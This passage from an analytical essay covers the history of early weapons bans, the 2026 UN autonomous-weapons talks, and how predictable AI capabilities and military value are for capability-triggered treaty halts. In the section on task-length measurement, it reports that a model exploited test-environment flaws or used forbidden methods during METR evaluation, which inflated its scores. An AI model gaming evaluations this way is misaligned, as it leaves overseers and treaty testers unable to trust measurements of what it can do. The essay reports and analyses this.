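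Rivals complicate the calculation further. Imagine eight great powers, as at The Hague, each with the same 30 percent chance of profiting from the weapon, and suppose that any one of them can end the ban. The chance that all eight find the weapon harmful is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6 percent, so the ban lapses 94 times in 100. A state that is hurt by the weapon will then usually suffer the loss anyway, only later. The temporary ban is now worth about −0.08, slightly less than having no ban at all. With only two powers it would still be worth 0.78. (The example treats each power's luck as independent, which exaggerates the problem, since a weapon that disappoints one army will often disappoint the next.)

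A defender of waiting could answer that a state without a ban can also change its mind and scrap a weapon that proves to be a mistake, but it can scrap only its own weapons. The Soviet biological programme grew after Nixon ended the American one in 1969. If scrapping the weapon removed the whole loss, having no ban would be worth 1.5, more than the temporary ban. In the original example, the state would need to escape nearly four fifths of the loss by its own efforts before having no ban became the better choice. When the harm comes mainly from rivals, a government that refuses a ban to keep its options open may be giving up the more valuable option of having nobody build the weapon.

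### Expiry dates, reviews and ways out

Treaty drafters have several ways to deal with unknown value. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has argued that states unsure how the gains from an agreement will be divided can limit its duration and renegotiate once they know. Her leading example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Some governments without such weapons, among them West Germany and Italy, did not want to renounce them forever. The treaty was therefore given an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995.

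That is the opposite of what happened to the balloon ban, and the voting rule may explain part of the difference. The nuclear treaty needed only a majority to continue, while the balloon ban needed each power to sign again, and France would not. The nuclear case is also easier because everybody knew in 1968 what the bomb could do, and the doubt was about whether particular countries would come to need it.

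If a ban has a review conference instead of an expiry date, the parties meet every few years, and the ban remains in force even if they cannot agree on anything. In the example with eight powers, an expiry date ends the ban unless all eight renew it. If the ban instead continued until all eight wanted to end it, the chance that all eight would want to is about 1 in 15,000. A power that found the weapon useful would have to leave openly and bear the blame.

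Most arms treaties allow a state to withdraw. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence in 2002, after giving six months' notice, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they would leave the convention against landmines. Withdrawal clauses make a ban easier to sign, but they also make it easier to abandon once the weapon looks valuable. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty to which the laser protocol belongs, partly guards against this. A state must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays legally bound until the war is over, although it could still breach the treaty.

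None of these clauses helps if the drafters cannot say what they are banning. One solution is to define the weapon by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins of any origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The 1972 ban therefore covers weapons made by genetic engineering, which began in earnest the following year, even if its drafters did not foresee them. But an inspector applying this definition has to judge intentions, because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a government that wants to cheat will say that it is making vaccines.

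A rule can also regulate the user instead of the device. Sauer writes in *Stepping back from the brink* that most people expect new law on autonomous weapons to require meaningful human control over the use of force, not to prohibit a category of weapons. Such a requirement would apply even to machines that nobody has designed yet. But lawyers would have to argue about how much control is meaningful, and the answer may differ between an officer who approves each shot and one who approves any shots within a given area and hour.

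### What a failed ban leaves behind

Some defenders of early bans concede that many fail but argue that a failed rule can still be useful. Lawyers build new rules from old ones, and a ban that armies have broken or outgrown still gives them wording, principles and precedents. The St Petersburg conference of 1868 banned exploding bullets and condemned weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men. In 1899, opponents of the expanding bullet drew on that ban. American military lawyers still examine each new bullet for unnecessary injury.

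The reply is plausible as legal history, but the intervals are long.

| Early rule | Later rule on the same or a similar weapon | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Expanding bullets, 1899 | 31 |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Geneva Protocol against the use of gas, 1925 | 26 |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, 1977 | 78 |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 94 |

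Bombing from the air is the hardest case for the reply. The conference of 1907 forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. Jurists drafted fuller rules for air warfare in 1923, but no power adopted them, and the Geneva conference of 1932 failed. Detailed treaty rules on protecting civilians from air attack came only in 1977, after the bombing of London, Hamburg and Tokyo. A government deciding in 1899 whether a ban was worth having would hardly have counted such late rules as a reason to agree to one.

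The sequence also does not prove that the early rule caused the later one. The states that agreed to the 1977 protocol had seen what bombers did, and might well have written much the same text without the earlier rule on balloons. Submarines offer a rough comparison. The 1899 conference adopted no rule on them, so there was no failed ban to build on. Yet in 1936 the naval powers agreed that a submarine must put a merchant ship's crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, a rule they took from the old custom for surface warships. Germany and the United States both disregarded it in the Second World War. Lawyers do need material to work with, but they can often find it without an early ban.

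### Autonomous weapons before the war in Ukraine

Autonomous weapons are the best current test of the argument, because governments began discussing them when most were hypothetical and continued well after armies began to use them. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty against developing, making or using "fully autonomous weapons", and cited drones, automatic ship defences and sentry guns as forerunners. A coalition of advocacy groups began campaigning for a ban in 2013. That year Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, urged countries to adopt national moratoriums, and the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold an expert meeting.

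According to Blanchard and Goussac, the view that autonomous weapons were "future weapons" shaped the response to them. Experts met from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of government experts followed. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The group could not agree on whether new law was needed, and governments have still not fully agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

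Casey-Maslen (2021) stated the main objection in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calling proposals for an outright ban "both premature and destined to fail". He thought they were premature because nobody yet knew whether autonomous weapons would protect civilians better or worse than other weapons, and destined to fail because most of the major military powers were already determined to field them.

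Each half of this argument is defensible. Together they amount to Collingridge's dilemma, since it was already too late to stop the technology when it was still too early to judge it. Mahan had made a similar demand for evidence about gas in 1899, but no army was acquiring gas weapons while the delegates waited. Anyone who calls a ban premature ought to name a date or a test after which it would no longer be premature. Otherwise they can go straight from arguing that it is too early for a ban to arguing that it is too late.

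### From the battlefield to the vote

Armies have good reasons to want these weapons. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, explains that a weapon without a human operator can in theory keep working when it loses its communication link. It can also make up for a shortage of soldiers, and if it is cheap, its owner can afford to lose it. The ability to work without a link, which in Watts's terms gives access, may be the most attractive to an army whose enemy jams radio signals.

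On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the station, and as it approached, an AI system picked the exact target, probably propane tanks. The New York Times reported the attack, and in Asia Times the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey treat it as a sign that a slide towards full autonomy is well under way.

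It is less clear how common such weapons are. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a leaflet of June 2026, describes them as already here and spreading fast. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) includes a more cautious account from November, in which activists say that armies have used drones able to strike independently in a few cases but have not rolled them out widely. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the lack of an agreed definition. If a human sends a drone to a petrol station and the drone then selects a tank, some governments will count it as autonomous and others as a guided weapon.

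Using a weapon does not prove its military value either. The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that a machine can recognise a target near a place its operators have chosen. It is weak evidence of how much such drones will help Russia win the war once Ukraine has learned to hide targets, use decoys or shoot the drones down. Estimates of the value of guided shells went wrong on this same point.

Governments have voted on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly every year since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted in November 2025, and the full Assembly voted on 1 December.

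| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The committee figures come from two reports by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support barely changed. Opposition doubled in the full Assembly and abstentions fell by half, so some governments had taken a side. In October 2026 the next resolution won 163 votes.

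These majorities are a weak measure of support for binding rules, because a yes vote committed a government to very little. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) called for work on the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not start any negotiations. A better measure is the joint statement of September 2025, in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

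### The talks of 2026

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted treaty negotiations to begin that year. On the last scheduled day of the experts' final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian resistance had put any agreement in doubt. The group did agree on a text, but Løvold (2026), who works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, calls it heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

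The decision went to a conference of the convention's parties in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, however, so a single government can block any proposal.

Løvold describes how the wording weakened over the last night. On Friday afternoon the delegates were considering a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. They tried a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. By two in the morning they were considering a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to negotiations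 of any kind. By half past three the states had settled on a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, with no mention of prohibitions.

### Did proof of value close the window?

The timing partly supports the view that it did. In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the Assembly's resolution, according to a United Nations summary. By September 2026, after nearly two more years of drone warfare, the United States was resisting rules too. But it had changed presidents in January 2025, and a vote for a mild resolution had never meant that it would accept a treaty.

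The main objection is that resistance to a ban began before autonomous weapons had proven their military value. Watts predicted this resistance in 2016, and in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Casey-Maslen described the major powers as determined to field the weapons. Those powers acted on the value they expected and did not need a demonstration, and the evidence from Ukraine is still too thin to count as one. If a ban was ever possible, their high expectations ended that possibility.

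For many other governments, use in war seems to have had the opposite effect. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, attributes the call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. The call dates from 2012, but campaigners had no victims to point to until the weapons were used in war. Governments took the problem more seriously once somebody had the weapon, as they did after the laser brochures of 1995. The laser ban then succeeded because the Pentagon dropped its opposition. The ICRC has cited that ban as proof that early action works, but neither Russia nor the United States has changed its position on autonomous weapons.

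The proposals have also become narrower. In 2012 campaigners wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC now proposes to prohibit only autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of use of the rest. This roughly fits Watts's remarks on deployment, since states that will not give up a fielded weapon may still accept rules for using it. The narrower approach also avoids having to describe the device. The war in Ukraine cannot explain the whole change, because the ICRC had already taken much the same position in 2021.

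Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States have no veto. Supporters of the landmine ban took that route in the 1990s and had a treaty within a few years. That treaty does not bind the United States, Russia or China, and an agreement on autonomous weapons reached the same way would probably start without at least two of them.

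## How far AI capabilities can be predicted

Diplomats who discussed autonomous weapons could point to drones that armies had already flown. States that agreed to a capability-triggered halt would have to describe an ability that no AI system yet has and decide how testers would recognise it. They would first need to forecast what a future system will be able to do, which is separate from judging what that ability would be worth in war.

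### Smooth error and sudden skills

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its average error on this task, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same fraction of the error that training can still remove. Developers can therefore predict the loss of a much larger model by training a few small ones and extending the curve. Because the loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, surprises on individual tokens mostly cancel out.

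A forecast about a single skill has no such protection. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that the loss of OpenAI's early GPT models followed the expected curve, while their scores in arithmetic, reasoning and translation rose abruptly once the models had tens of billions of parameters. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills at which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, concludes that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

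Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose all 20 tokens in an answer must be right, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the chance of an error on each token.

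| Computing power | Error per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 60% |

This model improves gradually, and anyone tracking its error per token could have predicted the whole table from the first three rows. Looking only at whole answers would still show two steps of near-total failure followed by a rapid rise.

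*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a later proposal by Du and colleagues to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Forecasters can predict a model's loss, but nobody knows at what loss a new skill will appear until some model reaches that point. Other researchers pointed out that even on a smooth measure, a jump can matter in practice if it carries a model from below some baseline to above it.

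Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the early examples, and their argument gives forecasters a method: find a measure that improves smoothly before the skill appears. To do this, forecasters must know which smaller steps make up the skill and how well a model must do each one. That is easy for multiplication but largely guesswork for a task no machine has done, such as planning a complete cyberattack. Negotiators who write the finished task into a treaty also adopt an all-or-nothing measure, on which the rise in capability will look abrupt whatever its cause.

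### Task length as a yardstick

Many forecasters now rely on a measure that pools a large number of tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled professionals whom it pays to attempt software tasks. It then runs AI systems on the same tasks and, for each system, fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. The figure measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long the system works on them.

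GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimates of the trend: the horizon of the best systems doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days counting only from 2023. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost sevenfold at the faster one. Over two years, it grows 13-fold or 48-fold. Forecasters therefore have to choose which years to base the trend on, and that choice matters more the further ahead they look.

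METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data much better than a straight line, but no theory explains why the doubling should continue or at what rate.

The measurements also have weaknesses. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a human eight hours or more. In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) warned that no task exceeds 30 hours and that the true horizon could often be half or double the estimate. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are much tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

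Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. More importantly, they found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress, as someone reading a threshold off it would assume, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

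The public series ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited flaws in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up.

| Treatment of these attempts | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
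| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings, so at the faster rate the choice of scoring rule makes a difference equal to about 20 months of progress. METR's usual rule is the sensible one, since a system that finds the answer key has not done the task, although finding the key also takes skill, which is not reassuring.

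### Forecasts that have come due

Several groups have asked people to predict AI progress and then checked the answers. The largest early exercise was a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the predictions on the first questions whose outcomes became known. Later surveys by the same institute and others covered more fields.

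| Forecast made | Capability | Median forecast or probability | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems, by end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, by end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
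| Around the end of 2024 | Cybench, computer security contests, by end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2024–25 | Matching a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | After 2030 | 2025 | Too slow |
| 2025 | Share of novices with AI who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Too high |
| August–September 2025 | AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 | Too slow |
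| November–December 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Too slow |

The three forecasts for the end of 2025 come from a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI, a research group, helped to analyse. They were the most accurate in the table, and were made only about a year ahead. The respondents were not typical, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three of the AI Futures Project's staff finished in the top 41, but they did worst on benchmarks where they had overestimated the pace of progress, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

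The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was probably partly luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, so the forecasters had predicted a score on a partly faulty test.

Most of these misses went in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a forecasting error than one unlikely event coming true. On four questions about AI, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the results that AI later achieved an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts gave them 24.6 percent. Across the 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from AI to carbon capture, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

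The software forecast was wrong by years. Experts expected a score of 33 percent at the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached it soon after they answered. A reader commented that a score of 33 percent meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so one lucky solution would have moved the score by almost seven points. The error is still too large for luck to explain.

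In a survey of April and May 2026, experts also predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability (its 80 percent horizon) by the end of the year. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every 131 days, as the 50 percent horizon has since 2023, it would rise from Mythos's figure to eight hours in about six months.

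### Biology in both directions

In biology, forecasters greatly underestimated AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. When the researchers then ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 could already do it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

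Other forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices with laboratory work. A randomised trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI systems from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet-only group would finish all three tasks. In fact, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group did, a difference that chance could easily produce. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with a median of 40 percent for the AI group.

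The two results are compatible, because an AI system can answer questions about a failed experiment better than a specialist while a beginner who follows its advice still contaminates the cells. The forecasters underestimated how well the system would answer questions and overestimated what a novice could do with its help. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer systems may well do better. Even so, predicting a system's test score is evidently a poor way to predict what people will accomplish with it.

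### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI gaining a skill before almost anyone expected it. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve one or greatly help to solve one. The median answer was 20 percent for 2030, according to Bazir's summary, and 60 percent for 2040. OpenAI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, within about a year, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on 8 September. Superforecasters then put the chance of another by the end of the year at 10 percent.

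On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Language models had solved their first even somewhat famous problem only six months earlier. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

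On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and still about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many of those forecasters had not updated their numbers, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026.

Most of the experts had expected AI to solve such a problem eventually, but they were wrong about when. Older forecasts of military technology made the same mistake. A state that signs a halt needs to know when a capability will arrive more than whether it will, because the date determines how long the state has to prepare tests and inspectors.

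Whether a forecast has come true also depends on its wording. Metaculus (2024) also asked when an AI "operating independently" would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude for much of the way and released code instead of a journal article, so on a strict reading his proof does not count, and it would not have triggered a treaty with the same wording.

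### What a test score leaves out

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) presented a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8 percent. Later models have scored several times higher with tools, which the models in the original test did not have, so the tools account for some of the gain.

Test scores can lag behind what AI systems can do. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that language models "had already begun to surpass experts a year ago", which SecureBio had not expected when it began comparing them with virologists. The skill had been in public use all that time, but nobody had tested for it. A halt triggered by this skill would have come a year late, even if everyone had followed the rules.

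Systems that companies have not released are even harder to assess. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. It had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the published account. METR says that OpenAI did not change its conclusions, but a rival government would want a stronger guarantee.

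A single score can also hide how reliable a system is. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded only sometimes at the rest. Small error rates compound over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

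Unreliability matters less when someone can check the result. If a system succeeds at a task one time in ten and its owner can recognise success, he has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 tries. A computer could check every line of the Riemann proof, so failed attempts waste only time and money. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not spread far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. It can differ even between those two fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* showed GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering.

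### Writing a threshold in advance

Forecasters can predict scores on an existing test of checkable skills about a year ahead, usually to within 20 percentage points. Over two or three years, a trend line gives a broad range that has been more useful than most experts' judgment. Nobody has shown much ability to predict when AI will first succeed at a particular hard task, or how much it will help people with physical work.

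This favours thresholds that name a score on a specified test over thresholds that name a feat, because a score rises gradually and gives some warning, which a feat may not. But a score threshold needs a large margin. Suppose states want to stop before any system has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The measurement may be off by a factor of two, so testers would have to call a halt at 20 hours. If they test only every six months, the horizon can grow 2.6-fold between tests at the current rate, which lowers the trigger to under 8 hours. If the measurement is accurate and a test falls just as the horizon reaches the trigger, the halt comes about ten months too early, and a state that is ahead will notice what it loses by stopping then.

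GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed that trigger on the strictest of METR's three counts. A treaty written now would need a higher trigger, in the range where METR considers its own tasks unreliable, so longer tests would have to be built before negotiators could agree on a number. Negotiators would also have to agree in advance on how to score a system that exploits the test, because in June 2026 that choice alone changed the result from 11 hours to more than 270.

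A score is not enough to define some dangers, so companies have tried to describe the ability itself. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework set a "high" level of biological and chemical risk, which a model would reach if it enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating to that level in 2025, and it did. They were also asked to forecast the rating for persuasion, but OpenAI removed that category from the framework in April of that year, so the question was never resolved. A company can change its own rules in this way. States could prevent such changes to an agreement by requiring every party's consent, but they would then need the same consent to replace a test that had stopped working.

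## How far the military value of AI can be predicted

Even if negotiators agreed on a test, a threshold and a scoring rule, they would still not know how much a system that passed the test would add to a state's ability to win a war. Most of the governments that misjudged a weapon in earlier negotiations were judging one that already worked, so even perfect forecasts of AI capabilities would leave much uncertainty about AI's military value.

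Legibility is how well the owner of a capability and its rivals can assess it, or its military value, in advance. For a negotiator, this means asking whether the owner can tell what the capability is worth, whether a rival can tell, and whether both can tell which of them would gain more. The answers can differ for the same weapon. In 1969 American officials had a good argument that germ weapons would add little to their own nuclear arsenal, but they knew almost nothing about Soviet plans for germ weapons.

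The owner of an AI system has trouble estimating its military value because the people who understand the system and the people who understand war usually work in different organisations. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. An estimate of military value needs both the company's knowledge of how its model scores on tests and the army's knowledge of what goes wrong at the front.

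A rival has even less evidence for judging an AI weapon's value. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a weapon with clever software may look like one without it, and that a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable method for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but they cannot yet produce evidence that every expert would accept.

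Rivals can observe some of what goes into a leading model, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. They can also observe how governments treat these models. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. A foreign government could infer from the order that Washington thought the models important, but not how useful they would be in a war.

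Judging which side would gain more is harder still, because each side also has to know its own weaknesses and its rival's. The same model can find a flaw in a computer network for an attacker and repair it for a defender. A state that runs more of its economy on networks has more to lose from attacks, unless it also repairs flaws faster.

### AI and four earlier weapons

The table compares AI with four weapons that states tried to ban early. The entries are rough judgments. The entries for the older weapons describe the situation around the time of the talks, except that the countermeasures listed for gas and bombers came later.

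| | Gas shells | Bomber aircraft | Biological agents | Blinding lasers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct object or general technology | Distinct | Distinct, but airliners could replace it | Distinct, but made with ordinary laboratory equipment | Distinct, but close to a rangefinder | General |
| Testing in peacetime | Possible, but nobody had done it | Yes for flight, no for the effect on a city | Large field trials, none against an army | Easy, since doctors knew the effect on the eye | Constant for software, very limited for whole campaigns |
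| Speed of countermeasures | Masks and drill, good by 1918 | Years, for shelters and evacuation plans | Slow, since the victim must first notice the disease | Fairly quick for known types of laser | Days to months for a software repair, years for neglected machines |
| Visibility to rivals | None before the first attack | High | Very low | High once makers advertised them | Low for models, higher for chips |
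| Dependence on organisation | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low | High for command systems, low for some cyberattacks |

The AI column is the only one in which several answers depend on which use is meant. A government could ask in 1995 what a blinding laser was worth and expect one answer. Asking this about AI is more like asking in 1890 what the internal combustion engine would be worth in war, when the answer would have had to include the aeroplane and the tank. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar comparison and observe that states regulated particular uses of engines and chemistry without regulating industry as a whole.

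### Daily use and hidden models

AI's military value is probably easier to judge than that of a gas shell. Gas shells had no civilian use, but programmers, scientists and clerks use AI every day and find out where it fails. An army considering the same system can learn from them how much supervision it needs. Independent groups also publish test results for the models that companies release.

Trials of AI tools are also quick and cheap, so testers can run many of them. The British Air Staff based its casualty forecasts on only 18 German aeroplane raids on London. If a tool succeeds one time in ten, 18 trials will usually measure that rate to within about 14 percentage points, while 1,000 trials, which a computer may finish overnight, will usually measure it to within about 2. Testers can also try a tool for breaking into computers on an exact copy of the software it will attack, whereas they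 cannot reproduce an opposing army, such as Russia's, to test a weapon against.

Even a thousand trials of an AI tool against today's defences measure only how it performs today. The Air Staff's worst mistake was to assume that people under attack would behave in 1940 as they had in 1917, and data from more raids in 1917 would not have corrected that assumption.

Secrecy also makes AI's military value harder to predict, because published scores cover only published models. Expectations may also be too high. Many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", but Lamberth and Scharre suspect that much of the rhetoric does not match actual spending. They expect opinions to become more realistic once armies have fielded real systems, but say those systems may by then be harder to regulate because forces will depend on them.

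The largest obstacle to prediction is integration, the work of fitting a system into the way an army collects intelligence, gives orders and checks results. Testing the software alone does not cover this work. On balance, AI's military value is easier to predict than that of earlier weapons when the task is narrow and someone can check the result, and harder when it depends on a whole army using the system well.

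### Whether a lead would be decisive

Some strategists think that this difficulty will not last, because the first state to build a superintelligent AI would win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out the reasoning. AI systems that improve AI could advance so quickly that a small head start becomes an enormous lead. The leader might then find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, so that the rival's nuclear weapons would no longer protect it.

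The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such plans and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead. Fearon's reply fits the history of missile defence, in which decoys and extra warheads cost far less than the shield they were meant to defeat. But humans designed those shields, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, past countermeasures are weak evidence that future ones will work. The comparison also gives no reason to be confident that the lead would be decisive, because people in the gorillas' position could not predict that either.

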